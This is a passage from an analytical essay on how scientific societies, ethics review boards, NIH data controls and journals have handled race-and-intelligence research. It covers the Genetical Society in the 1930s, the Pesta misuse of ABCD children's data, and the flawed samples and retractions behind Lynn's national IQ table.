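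Such letters persuaded the society's president, Oliver Smithies, who proposed dropping the draft and wrote a more even-handed one himself. Richard Lewontin, a Harvard geneticist and prominent critic of Jensen, protested that a handful of objectors had outweighed a huge majority. After a special meeting at Chicago's O'Hare airport, the committee produced a compromise. In it, the committee said it had found no convincing evidence for or against a genetic difference in intelligence between races, and condemned racism whatever the answer. Of the 1,488 members who voted, 94 per cent supported publication. The statement appeared in a supplement to the society's journal in July 1976 and had very little influence.

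The historian William Provine blamed poor publicity and geneticists' naivety about ethics. The letters weaken the charge of naivety, because they show that Turner and several others understood the moral problem well. Serpico argues instead that the text lost its force as the committee tried to satisfy everyone. He is probably right about how the text was received, but the revision also improved the argument, because the case for equal treatment no longer seemed to depend on what geneticists might discover.

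### The Genetical Society and Nazi race science

William Bateson kept Britain's Genetical Society apart from the eugenicists to protect a young science from demands for useful results. He considered eugenics a noble aim and was not trying to stop it.

The two organisations were separate, but some people belonged to both. The eugenicists' 1927 recruiting letter, part of their campaign for a sterilisation bill, came from five such members, including Ronald Fisher and Julian Huxley. Aylward and colleagues quote a protest that the potato geneticist Redcliffe Salaman sent to *The Times* in 1930, after the eugenicists had published new proposals. Salaman wrote that pure geneticists had unwisely held themselves "rather sternly aloof" from eugenics, and he feared that their silence let eugenicists speak as though the whole profession agreed with them.

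In autumn 1933 the rabbit breeder E. C. Richardson suggested that the Genetical Society oppose the Nazis' unscientific claims about Jews. The society's committee preferred to wait until the Nazis "had committed themselves rather more deeply". The following May, *The Times* quoted a Nazi official who defined a Jew as anyone with more than 10 per cent "Jewish blood". Richardson wrote to J. B. S. Haldane, the society's president, and proposed a letter to the newspaper explaining that heredity does not work by percentages of blood. He was sure every member would approve.

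Haldane had already warned students at University College London about the Nazis, and he sympathised with Richardson in private. But he doubted that such a letter was the society's business, and thought "more harm would be done by splitting the society than good by protesting". He advised Richardson to propose a motion. At the annual meeting on 30 June 1934, Richardson moved that the committee be able to give the society's views in the press on any scientific question about heredity. Salaman, who was Jewish, seconded the motion, which lost by ten votes to five.

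Some of the ten may have objected to giving the committee such a general power, since the motion did not mention the Nazis. A letter to *The Times* would probably not have changed German policy. But Richardson was asking the society to correct an elementary error in its own subject, which required no political expertise. The anatomist Grafton Elliot Smith had just written to *The Times* about Nazi race biology, apparently on behalf of the Royal Anthropological Institute, so not all learned societies were silent.

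### Verschuer's return to a university

Otmar von Verschuer directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology in Berlin during the war. Josef Mengele, his former assistant, sent the institute blood samples and body parts from prisoners at Auschwitz. After the war a tribunal classed Verschuer as a Nazi "fellow traveller" and fined him 600 marks. In 1951 the University of Münster made him its professor of human genetics.

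Verschuer needed colleagues to vouch for him. Fisher's 1948 reference excused his support for the Nazis and attested to the "unquestioned value" of his research before the war. It left out the war years, when the material from Auschwitz arrived. Aylward and colleagues think the letter would have carried extra weight because Fisher was a Cambridge professor and a recent president of the Genetical Society. The society had taken no position on Verschuer, but its neutrality did not cover the private opinions of former presidents, which still carried some of the office's prestige.

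### Psychologists and behaviour geneticists

The Society for the Psychological Study of Social Issues, a division of the APA, responded to Jensen much faster than the geneticists did, publishing a statement in May 1969, a few months after his article. The society correctly stated that no direct evidence supported an innate difference in intelligence between races. It also called any claim about the hereditary share of intelligence unwarranted, which went too far given the evidence from twins and adopted children. Because psychologists had founded the society in 1936 to work on social problems, its members expected it to take positions, and hereditarians could more easily dismiss its statement as political.

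In 1995 the president of the Behavior Genetics Association, Glayde Whitney of Florida State University, organised a symposium on group differences for its annual meeting. Whitney had made his name by studying taste in mice. Public Seminar's *Can Behavior Genetics Free Itself From Racial Supremacy* (2019) reports that Jensen, J. Philippe Rushton and David Rowe argued at the symposium that racial differences in behaviour were genetic. The psychologist John Loehlin asked cautiously whether such research was worth the bother. In his presidential address, Whitney answered with an emphatic yes and suggested that genes might explain racial differences in crime.

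Members disagreed about whether the association had a duty to denounce Whitney. His critics thought a presidential address gave his views the association's authority. Others thought a scientific body should not punish a member for raising a hypothesis, however offensive. The association did not expel him, and its president-elect, Pierre Roubertoux, resigned in protest. In 1998 Whitney wrote the foreword to a book by David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader. He kept his post at Florida State. Salon (1999) reports that he received $87,700 from the Pioneer Fund for work on "behavior genetics in human affairs".

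The sociologist Aaron Panofsky tried to explain such tolerance in his book *Misbehaving Science*. Most behaviour geneticists were not racists, and many were on the political left. But after Jensen's article, critics attacked behaviour genetics as a whole more often than particular studies, so its members defended even colleagues whose views they disliked. According to New Scientist (2014), behaviour geneticists then found it harder to tell constructive criticism from attempts to destroy their field, and they became less willing to criticise one another. It also reports that because funding was scarce and the field's status low, publicity became a way to get ahead, and provocative claims brought publicity. Panofsky calls the result "persistent, ungovernable controversy". Public Seminar's interview with him, *What to Do About Racial Supremacy in Behavior Genetics* (2019), adds in its introduction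 that the field had no agreed methods or theories that could settle a dispute.

Panofsky's explanation fits the association's behaviour in 1995, but it is hard to test. Some members may have thought that Whitney was asking a legitimate question, and would have opposed a censure even if nobody had ever attacked their field. If Panofsky is right, outside critics are more likely to get help from people inside a field when they criticise a specific claim rather than the whole field.

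### The case for and against neutrality

A society that takes political positions speaks for members who may disagree and who joined only for the journal and the meetings. It may drive some of them out, and politicians who dislike its positions may stop trusting its science. An organised group can also take control of its statements. Bateson's policy of separation helped to prevent the Genetical Society from endorsing the sterilisation bill, which it might well have done if it had routinely issued political statements under Reginald Punnett, its president from 1930 to 1932.

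But when a society stays silent, other people can still speak in the field's name, as Salaman complained. Eugenicists did so in Britain, and Shockley and Jensen, neither of whom had trained in genetics, made genetic arguments to the American public. ASHG's neutrality was also inconsistent. It campaigned for a law on genetic discrimination, an issue that affected its members' patients and research volunteers, in the same years that it declined to answer *The Bell Curve*. Its defenders could reply that it knew more about genetic testing than about the statistics of IQ. That defence is fair for *The Bell Curve* but not for sickle cell screening in 1972.

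The case for neutrality therefore depends partly on the subject. Geneticists knew in 1934 that heredity does not work by percentages of blood, and they knew in 1972 that carriers of one sickle cell gene are usually healthy. A society can correct such errors without taking a political position. Race and intelligence was a much harder subject because members disagreed about the evidence, yet ASHG's leaders adopted a general policy of silence largely to avoid that one subject. A neutral society could also require its officers to say when they are speaking only for themselves, which might have limited the damage from Whitney's address.

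A society can check its members' view by holding a vote, and the Genetics Society of America collected more than a thousand votes in about two months. It then lost a year and a half looking for wording that hardly anybody would oppose. It could have corrected the flaw that Turner found, held a second vote, and published the result with the number of dissenters and their reasons. Readers would then have known what most geneticists thought and how many disagreed, and the minority would not have had to pretend to agree.

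## Ethics review and control of research data

The American Society of Human Genetics largely let its members decide how to treat patients and research participants. Starting in the 1960s, the US government required ethics review, in which a committee checks how a research project treats its participants and can require changes or refuse approval. This protects the people a researcher studies, but much of the damage from eugenic research fell on people no eugenicist had examined, such as the immigrants Congress kept out after 1924.

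### From Nuremberg to the review board

In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted 16 of 23 defendants, most of them doctors, in a trial about experiments on concentration-camp prisoners and the murder of disabled people. Some of the experimenters had been looking for cheap ways to sterilise large numbers of people. The verdict included ten principles, now called the Nuremberg Code, the first of which makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Many American researchers thought the code applied only to Nazis.

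In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. Its doctors misled the men about their illness and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, objected in 1966. In 1969 officials asked a panel of doctors for advice, and the panel recommended continuing the study and leaving the men untreated, probably because most of its members shared the researchers' view of the matter. The study ended only after the Associated Press exposed it in 1972.

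Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. It required institutions to set up review boards if they wanted federal money for health research on people, and it created a national commission to work out ethical principles for research on people. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles: respect for persons, which requires consent; beneficence, which requires researchers to weigh harms against benefits; and justice, which forbids them to keep choosing poor or confined people because they are easy to recruit.

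An American board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The federal *Institutional Review Board Guidebook* describes how they should decide:

1. Identify the risks that come from the research itself.
2. Check that the researchers have reduced these risks as far as possible.
3. Identify the probable benefits.
4. Judge whether the benefits to participants, and the importance of the knowledge, justify the risks.
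5. Make sure that participants will get an accurate description of both.
6. Decide how often to review the project once it is running.

Boards also check privacy protections and scientific design. A study too badly designed to yield useful data exposes people to risk for nothing. If the risks are no greater than those of daily life or a routine examination, a board can use a faster procedure and sometimes waive consent.

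Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), boards weighing a study's risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The guidebook's examples include associations between race or gender and intelligence.

This makes the calculation lopsided. A board reviewing a study of race and intelligence may count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit, but may not count what a government might do with it as a risk. Still, there are good reasons for the clause. Nobody can reliably predict long-range effects, and in 1913 many American scientists would have regarded those of eugenic research as its main attraction. Board members who could weigh such effects could also veto any study whose conclusions they disliked.

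### Whether a board would have stopped the Eugenics Record Office

The regulation would probably not have applied to the Eugenics Record Office, because private donors, the Harrimans and Carnegie, funded it. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the US health department's text of the rules, covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. But many institutions now review all their research on people, whoever pays for it, so Carnegie might have had a review board anyway.

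Most of the office's fieldwork would then have needed approval. Under the regulation, a living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information by interacting with them or obtains identifiable private information about them. If a woman told a fieldworker about her brother's drinking and her dead grandfather's, she and her brother would be subjects, but her grandfather would not.

A board could have objected on several grounds. The brother had not agreed to anything, and residents of institutions were hardly free to refuse. The files recorded named people as feebleminded or criminal, and the guidebook warns boards about studies that could "label" or "stigmatize" participants. The design was also poor, as David Heron showed in 1913. But scientists from the same institution would have helped the board judge the design, and in 1913 many of them thought the work respectable.

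The board would most likely have asked for consent forms, and for codes instead of names. This would have protected the families and made the pedigrees much harder to collect. It would not have affected Harry Laughlin's most influential work. He counted inmates of prisons and mental institutions by national origin, and such totals identify nobody. His model sterilisation law was not research, and neither were the operations that states carried out under such laws. The effects of these laws on people outside the study are the policy effects that the clause excludes from a board's review. Boards of this kind would have the same weakness in AI research, where most of the people at risk take no part in the study.

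The current regulation also exempts public health surveillance that a health authority has authorised. A state that regarded feeblemindedness as a threat to public health could have tried to use such an exemption.

### Harm to groups

Group harm is harm that research causes to people who share a trait with the participants but did not take part. After Patricia Jacobs's 1965 paper on men with an extra Y chromosome, the US National Institute of Mental Health paid Digamber Borgaonkar of Johns Hopkins University to look for the condition in Maryland. He tested thousands of boys, some in juvenile institutions and others from poor, mostly Black families in a free medical programme. Many of the blood samples had been taken for other purposes, and parents had not agreed to the test. The researchers stopped after press reports and a civil-liberties lawsuit in 1970, then resumed with consent forms.

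The consent forms now let a parent refuse, but they did not protect other boys with an extra Y chromosome from the belief that they were born criminals. Researchers could correct that belief only by studying more such men. In 1976 Herman Witkin and colleagues reported on more than 4,000 tall men in Copenhagen. The few with an extra Y had more convictions than the others, but mostly for minor offences, and the researchers found no sign that they were especially violent. A ban on such research would have protected some boys from being labelled, but it would also have left the belief uncorrected.

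The Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to Arizona State University researchers in the early 1990s because the tribe was worried about diabetes. The consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration from Asia. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of these uses at a doctoral student's presentation in 2003. The tribe sued in 2004, and in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining blood.

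Therese Markow, the geneticist who led the work, maintained that the consent form covered it. Even if she was right, the form recorded only the agreement of the people who signed it, but a finding of inbreeding reflects on every member of a small tribe. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origin in the canyon, and members feared it could weaken their claim to the land. The settlement set no legal precedent, so it did not establish whether researchers owe anything to the group as well as to individual donors.

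The Human Genome Diversity Project tried to solve this problem in advance. Luca Cavalli-Sforza, one of the two geneticists who answered Arthur Jensen in 1970, proposed it with several colleagues in 1991. They wanted DNA from hundreds of populations, and thought the results would undermine racism by showing how little populations differ. Indigenous organisations feared that companies would patent their genes, and some called it the "vampire project". The organisers then drafted a protocol under which researchers would ask both the group and each donor for permission.

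Critics of group consent asked who could speak for a people with no government, and what would happen to members who disagreed with their leaders. The original project never got the money it needed. In 2002 a much smaller collection opened in Paris, with cells from about a thousand people in some fifty populations. Cavalli-Sforza had publicly opposed racial theories for twenty years, but he and his colleagues consulted the people they wanted to study only after those people objected.

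### The genome project's own ethics programme

Review boards look at one study at a time, so they seldom ask what a whole field is doing. In 1988 James Watson, who was about to lead the US Human Genome Project, promised to spend part of its budget on studying the ethical, legal and social implications of the work. The resulting research programme started in 1990 with about 3 per cent of the genome budget at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The share soon rose to 5 per cent, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993.

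Critics said that scholars who depend on a project for their income are unlikely to call for it to stop. The programme also took the genome project as given, and its work focused on how to manage the consequences. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the programme's advisory group, later wrote that Watson had told her he wanted a group that would talk and never get anything done.

Defenders reply that little of the work would have been done without the guaranteed share, because no other funder offered money on that scale. Independent referees chose the grants, and much of the research helped the campaign for the 2008 law against genetic discrimination. The programme's advisers also wrote the rebuttal of *The Bell Curve* that the American Society of Human Genetics declined to endorse. But Andrews resigned in 1996, complaining that the advisory group lacked independence. The programme seems to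 have worked well on problems that geneticists also wanted to solve, such as discrimination by insurers, and less well when its work embarrassed them.

The fixed share protects the programme from scientists who would rather spend the money on sequencing, but not from a government that wants to reorganise the institute funding it. In 2025, the Trump administration's budget plan for 2026 proposed merging the genome institute into a larger one.

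### The misuse of children's data

NIH has another way to control research besides review boards: it decides who may use the data it stores from many of the studies it funds. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026), a *New York Times* investigation, described how a small group got around this control. The data came from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which followed more than 11,000 children with brain scans, tests and DNA samples, and from a Philadelphia study that collected similar information from about 9,500. In its publicity for families, the ABCD Study used a cartoon of a Black child who was glad that scientists were keeping the information safe.

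Applicants must hold a senior research post, have their institution's support and describe what they plan to do. Bryan Pesta, a tenured professor at Cleveland State University, met these conditions, but his main collaborator, a graduate student called John Fuerst, did not. In March 2018 Fuerst wrote to Pesta that a study of sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get data for a study of race and intelligence. Another collaborator, Emil Kirkegaard, who later led research at the Human Diversity Foundation, suggested that they "mask the nature of the study with usual medical terms".

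Pesta gave NIH and his own university different descriptions of his plans. The details come from the lawsuit he brought after the university dismissed him, and from Judge Helene White's opinion for the appeals court, *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (2025).

| Date in 2018 | Sent to | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April | NIH | To test whether the sexes differ in general cognitive ability |
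| 15 July | NIH | To test whether ancestry predicts mental health |
| 11 September | Cleveland State | To ask why some people and groups are smarter than others, and whether ancestry predicts it |
| 19 September | NIH | To test how well genetic scores for education and schizophrenia work across ethnic groups |

The university approved the September request, which was for a sabbatical, and raised no objection to the subject.

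In August 2019 Pesta, Fuerst, Kirkegaard and Jordan Lasker published a paper based on the Philadelphia data in a journal that Pesta edited. They claimed that African Americans with more European ancestry scored higher on cognitive tests and that genes were probably part of the reason. Their only measure of the families' circumstances was the parents' education. The Philadelphia data did not include the children's skin colour, so Pesta uploaded the children's genetic data, without NIH's permission, to a Dutch server that predicts skin colour.

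Kevin Bird, a geneticist, and several colleagues complained. NIH ordered Pesta to stop using the Philadelphia data in September 2019 and began an investigation, but about a year later it approved his request for the ABCD data. When McIntire asked why, NIH did not answer. In May 2021, NIH barred Pesta from its genetic databases for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever imposed. The university dismissed him in February 2022.

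White notes that NIH found Fuerst apparently still had Philadelphia data despite the penalty and refused to destroy them. The group has produced at least 16 papers from the two studies. In one, Fuerst ranked the intelligence of ten-year-olds by ethnic group, although only 17 were in the group he called Pacific Islander. Charts based on the ABCD data reached hundreds of thousands of people on social media, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok have cited some of the papers. Pesta and Fuerst's own foundation had received tens of thousands of dollars from the Pioneer Fund.

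Ethics review played almost no part until it was too late to prevent the misuse of the data. Because the data carried no names, NIH did not require a university board to approve projects that stayed within an approved data request. Cleveland State's investigators decided that Pesta had needed the board's approval because he had gone beyond his requests. So the board would have seen the project only if Pesta had reported that he was breaking his agreement.

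The ABCD Study's leaders knew about the misuse before McIntire's article but did not tell the families. In their *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents*, they explained that they had wanted to avoid causing distress or drawing more attention to the papers. They also stressed that nobody had released any child's identity. Some parents told McIntire that they would never have taken part if they had known about such uses. Removing names protects children from being identified, but it does not stop people from using the data to claim that Black children are less intelligent by nature. That claim harms children whether or not they were in the study.

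McIntire counted at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which people obtained NIH genetic data improperly, used them for unapproved purposes or left them open to theft. NIH approved more than 92,000 requests in that time, so known incidents are rare, but the true number is probably higher. *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that NIH learned of violations from researchers' own reports and from whistleblowers, and did not check systematically.

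### The charge of censorship

Pesta says the university punished him for his conclusions. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, his lawyer Kelly (2026) argues that the third NIH request covered the 2019 paper. The request did mention intelligence and separate analyses of white and African American samples. Members of the university's investigating committee had also written to one another that Pesta's research was harmful and unethical.

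The appeals court had rejected this argument. In the third request, Pesta had proposed to compare ways of constructing genetic scores, and admitted he had not yet written about that. The paper instead drew conclusions about the causes of racial differences. White also cited the Dutch server, Fuerst's access to the data and Pesta's failure to report the paper. She found the committee's apparent failure to pass Pesta's questions to witnesses "concerning", but saw no evidence that the paper's content had led to the dismissal. Pesta's union had declined to take his case to arbitration.

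The court was probably right, since the breaches were serious and the university had known about the research topic in advance. A researcher with more popular conclusions might have received a lighter penalty for the same breaches, but Pesta produced no example of this.

Kali Jerrard objects more broadly to NIH's policy of discouraging "stigmatizing research" in *The Activist Veto* (2026), a newsletter from the National Association of Scholars, which opposes what it sees as political influence on universities. She argues that misuse by some scientists does not justify withholding taxpayer-funded data. She quotes James Lee, who said in 2022 that NIH refuses data to scientists whose work might enter "forbidden territory". Lee argues that these refusals also hold back medical research, because intelligence and education affect the risk of many diseases.

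NIH's defenders can answer that families gave the data on certain conditions, and that refusing data does not stop anyone from publishing. This is a good answer when researchers can get data elsewhere, but when NIH holds the only large collection, its officials in effect decide who can study a question. Derrington, a paediatrician and ethicist, supports stronger protection but warns in *Open Science, Counterscience, and the Limits of Trust* that judgements about who is a legitimate researcher are open to bias and political change. Within weeks of President Trump's return to office in 2025, NIH removed skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from its description of stigmatising research for one large database. Derrington would prefer that researchers analyse data on a central system without being able to download it, and that participants have control over how others use their data.

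### What the tighter rules cost

NIH has introduced several kinds of control since 2025:

- Users of its restricted genetic data must meet a federal computer-security standard, NIST SP 800-171. Penn's *NIH Data Management and Access Requirements for Sharing Genomic Data* gives the starting date as 25 January 2025 and lists ABCD among the databases covered.
- Institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela lost access in April 2025, according to NIH's *Implementation Update*. A researcher in China had obtained ABCD data in 2024 by faking an affiliation with an American university.
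- Applicants for ABCD data must complete training in responsible use, and people with a record of data misuse or scientific misconduct are ineligible.
- NIH's databases must log what users do and verify who they are. GAO reports that the databases had to comply fully from February 2026.

The security standard has slowed ordinary research. In *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, Michelman (June 2026) described the case of Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville. Lynn wanted only brain scans and questionnaires from the ABCD Study, but the standard applied to all the study's data. His group lost access for two months because the university had no suitable servers. Wake Forest CTSI told researchers in *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) that more than 25 internal teams were working on 110 security controls,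 and that the work might last into 2026. Academic computing centres complained in CASC's response, *NIH Controlled Access Data Policy and Proposed Revisions* (2026), that the standard suits office computers better than the large shared machines that researchers increasingly need.

Most of these measures would not have stopped Pesta. He was a professor at an American university, which had approved his requests. He had already broken a security promise by analysing the data on his own computer instead of a university laptop. The rule on previous misuse might not have kept him from the ABCD data either, since NIH approved that request before it had finished investigating him. A reviewer who compared his proposals with his publications, or asked the university what he was working on, would have had a better chance of stopping him. NIH could also have refused new requests from anyone under investigation,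 which would not have affected Lynn.

### Whether review boards protect anyone

Review boards have existed across the United States for half a century, but there is little direct evidence that they prevent harm. In 2011, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of boards. The studies mostly measured how boards were organised, how long they took and how much their decisions varied, and did not establish whether participants were any safer. Congress's auditors reported in 2023 that the government had not worked out how to measure boards' effectiveness. The health department's research-protection office carried out routine inspections of only three or four of about 2,300 boards a year.

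Supporters of ethics review point out that nobody has uncovered a study like Tuskegee that began in the United States after 1974. They also argue that researchers drop or improve dangerous plans because they know a board will read them, a benefit that leaves little evidence. Both points are plausible, but lawsuits, newspapers and changes in medical training could have had the same effects.

There is better evidence that review boards are inconsistent. Lee Green and colleagues submitted the same low-risk study of medical care to the boards of 43 veterans' clinics and hospitals. One board exempted it from review, ten used the fast procedure, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time.

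Delay can also harm patients. Bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units fell by about two thirds after hospitals adopted a simple checklist. In 2007 federal officials decided that the checklist project should have had full ethics review, and its expansion to other states stopped until they reversed their position the next year.

Researchers could test ethics boards more directly by sending them realistic proposals with known ethical flaws and counting how many of the flaws they catch. Some proposals would need the kind of flaw that mattered in eugenics, such as a study that treats its participants well but asks them biased questions. If boards caught missing consent forms but approved biased questions, institutions would know to have someone else check for bias.

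## Journal policies, retractions and disclosure

Review boards seldom ask whether a study's questions are biased. Journals are better placed to ask, because their editors and reviewers see the finished paper. They can refuse it, or retract it after publication, for three kinds of reason:

- The work is unsound, because its data or methods cannot support its conclusions.
- Its publication is likely to harm people.
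- Its author's motives are suspect.

Journals often give two or three of these reasons at once, so readers cannot tell which one decided the matter. All three came up in the dispute over Richard Lynn, the British psychologist who wrote the Pioneer Fund's history, and his table of average IQs by country.

### How Lynn calculated "national IQs"

Lynn published his first international comparison of IQ in 1991. He put the average at about 100 for Europeans, 105 for East Asians and 70 for Africans, and concluded that the differences were substantially genetic. In 2002 he and Tatu Vanhanen, a Finnish political scientist, extended the comparison to 185 countries. They had test results for 81 and estimated the rest, mostly from neighbouring countries. Lynn and his successor, David Becker, later updated the figures.

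For each country, Lynn looked for published studies in which researchers had given people a mental test. He converted the scores to a scale on which the British average is 100 and adjusted them for the Flynn effect, the rise in average scores over time. Few of the original researchers had wanted to measure a whole nation. Many were comparing malnourished children with healthy ones, or adults with and without malaria, and some had warned against using their results to compare populations.

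Rebecca Sear, a professor of psychology at Brunel University of London, and six co-authors described the samples' faults in an essay for the health news site STAT (2024). The figure for the Dominican Republic came from 34 people. Namibia's came from 103 schoolchildren from an ethnic group that makes up 7 per cent of the population. Botswana's came from 140 adolescents who do not seem to have been citizens.

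Lynn's IQ figure for Angola, a country of 35 million, came from 19 people, about whom almost nothing is known except that they did not have malaria. IQ scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so even if the 19 had been a random sample of Angolans, the standard error of their average would be 15/√19, or 3.4 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 7 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 1 point either side would take a random sample of about 860 people. But the 19 were not drawn at random, so even the wider interval understates the uncertainty. If they all came from one district, testing 860 people there would give a precise average for that district but not for Angola.

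### Which samples Lynn left out

Small samples make the figures imprecise but do not necessarily bias them. Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas (2010), in *The dangers of unsystematic selection methods and the representativeness of 46 samples*, tested whether Lynn's choice of samples biased his figures. They had estimated the average IQ for sub-Saharan Africa at about 80, against Lynn's figure of just under 70. Lynn and a colleague, Gerhard Meisenberg, replied that many of the higher-scoring samples came from elites, and listed the samples they rejected as unrepresentative.

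Two doctoral students then rated 46 samples on five criteria, such as whether the researchers had selected people at random and whether the people were healthy. The students did not know the samples' average scores or which ones Lynn had accepted. The five criteria together explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in whether he and Meisenberg accepted a sample, while the sample's average IQ explained 56 per cent. The two men had accepted every sample that averaged below 70 and rejected every one above 85.

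They also applied their reasons for rejection unevenly:

| Reason for rejecting a sample | Average IQ of the rejected sample | Average IQ of accepted samples with the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| Children's ages unknown | 91 | 63 to 72 |
| Pupils at a fee-paying school | 96 | 59 and 72 |
| Well-educated test-takers | 84 | 70 |
| Test agreed poorly with other tests | 94 | 68 |

The critics' own estimate does not show that Africans are innately less able either. In *A systematic literature review of the average IQ of sub-Saharan Africans* (2010), they suggested interpreting the estimate in light of the Flynn effect and called for more research on whether Western tests are biased against African test-takers.

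### The case for the figures

Noah Carl defends Lynn in *Are Richard Lynn's national IQ estimates flawed?* (2025), which appeared in *Aporia*, the magazine that the Human Diversity Foundation published. Carl points out that neither side conceded much in 2010 and that Lynn had a reason for his exclusions, since private-school pupils are not typical of a poor country. That is a fair reason, but Lynn did not apply it to the fee-paying pupils who scored 59 and 72.

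Other defenders rely on agreement with independent data. Cremieux, in *National IQs Are Valid*, calls the estimates "replicable" and "meaningful". Lynn and Vanhanen's figures correlate at almost 0.9 with countries' results in international school tests, a correlation that random errors could not produce. But a correlation does not change if every country's distance from 100 is doubled, so it cannot show whether the African average is nearer 70 or 80. The school tests have not settled that question either, since Lynn and Meisenberg converted the results into an African average of 66, while their critics got about 82.

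The errors are also large where nobody suspects a bias against the country. Stone points out in a reply to the defenders that the database's results for Singapore range from 97 to 123. Some of Lynn's critics are hereditarians. Carl quotes the philosopher Nathan Cofnas, who called the work on national IQ "profoundly flawed". A writer on the blog Astral Codex Ten who is sympathetic to the numbers called Lynn's methods "somewhat opportunistic".

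The broad pattern may be real, since children who get less schooling and more disease tend to score lower on tests. But the table cannot support conclusions that depend on the size of the gaps or on particular countries. Anyone can judge this from the samples alone, without considering Lynn's politics or the effects of his work.

### Fourteen years to a retraction

The journal *Intelligence* printed Lynn and Meisenberg's defence and the critics' rejoinder in the same volume in 2010. Longino recommends this kind of open criticism, but researchers elsewhere went on using the table. One of them told Retraction Watch, a news site about withdrawn papers, that people in developing countries were far from such debates and under pressure to publish.

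In July 2023 critics wrote to *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* about a 2010 paper that used the table, and in January 2024 the editors decided to retract the paper. It had argued that infectious disease lowers a country's average IQ, an environmental explanation that hereditarians had no special reason to like. In their notice, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'* (2024), the editors mentioned "potential harms" but gave "manifest problems in the data" as their reason.

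Christopher Hassall and Thomas Sherratt had used the same data in *Intelligence* in 2011 to illustrate a statistical method. They said the method was sound regardless of the data, and that they reached the same conclusions with school-test results. Hassall was reluctant to retract the whole paper, but both men wanted the journal to warn readers about the data. A correction seems right in their case, because a retraction would also discard a method that works.

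Some journals have chosen milder remedies than retraction. Psych's *Expression of Concern* (2019) reclassified as opinion an essay in which Lynn looked back on 68 years of research on race and intelligence, and advised readers to treat its statements with scepticism. In 2020 a paper's authors asked *Psychological Science* to retract it because they had relied on Lynn's table.

Sear wants journals to retract every paper based on the table, because each one "effectively justifies the use of the database". By late 2025 she had listed 174 such studies, written to 18 journals and obtained two retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database*. The second was for a 2023 paper on electromagnetism and gender inequality, which the publisher had reviewed again before withdrawing it. Wicherts said Becker had fixed some problems in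 the newer versions of the table, but advised against using them until somebody had rigorously validated them.

Retraction rates differ between publishers by a factor of about 100, according to a study by Jonas Oppenlaender reported in Library Learning Space (2026). Elsevier, which owns *Intelligence*, had the lowest rate of nine large publishers. Oppenlaender attributes the differences to editorial culture and detection methods as well as misconduct.

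When Sear first complained to Elsevier about a paper, the company declined to investigate and left the decision to the editor. *Intelligence* had published at least 43 of Lynn's articles, and he had sat on its editorial board until 2018, so leaving decisions to its editor meant asking people to reverse judgements that they or their colleagues had made. In *Journals that published Richard Lynn's racist 'research' articles should retract them* (2024), Samorodnitsky, Bird and colleagues therefore called on publishers to run independent investigations.

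In December 2024 Elsevier said it was reviewing papers in its journals that used the table. Lynn alone had published more than 100 papers with the company. About a year later a spokesperson told Retraction Watch that outside scientists were helping Elsevier with "gathering a consensus on the flaws" and that the work was "nearing completion", but gave no findings. Even with a consensus, someone will have to check how far each paper's conclusions depend on the table before deciding what to do with that paper.

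### New editors at *Intelligence*

The psychologist Douglas Detterman founded the journal *Intelligence* in 1977, partly because other journals often rejected intelligence research without review. His successor, Richard Haier, wrote that the controversy over Jensen's 1969 article had made some journals and universities reluctant to deal with such research. According to Haier (2020), critics had attacked the journal over the years for publishing findings about group differences.

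When Haier retired, Elsevier chose Samuel Greiff and Dragos Iliescu to succeed him from January 2025. Rindermann (2025), in *The unfortunate appointment process for the editorship of the journal Intelligence*, complains that Elsevier ignored Haier's suggestions and did not consult the International Society for Intelligence Research. Rindermann, a member of the editorial board, also thought the new editors were a poor fit. Iliescu had published little in the journal. Greiff had edited another journal that printed an article linking intelligence research to eugenics, and had then rejected Rindermann's reply to it.

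Rindermann had a grievance, and Elsevier never answered his email, so his account is partial. Iliescu specialises in psychological testing, which is close to the study of intelligence. But the complaint about procedure is reasonable whatever one thinks of the old editors. Carl suggests that the review of Lynn's work may have led to the change. Elsevier did not explain its choice, so outsiders cannot tell whether it wanted better checks on papers or fewer papers on an embarrassing subject.

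Most of the editorial board resigned. In *Is the Journal Intelligence & Cognitive Abilities Necessary*, Coyle describes how he and Haier founded a rival that month, ISIR's *Intelligence & Cognitive Abilities*, and began accepting manuscripts in February. Most of the old board joined them. Authors and reviewers at the new journal do not learn each other's names, and it is presented as "an unbiased platform" for research on human intelligence.

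The new journal has made it easier for these researchers to publish regardless of what Elsevier decides, much as hereditarians could turn to the Pioneer Fund when other funders refused them. It may also separate them from their critics. The most damaging analysis of Lynn's samples appeared in *Intelligence*, where his readers would see it.

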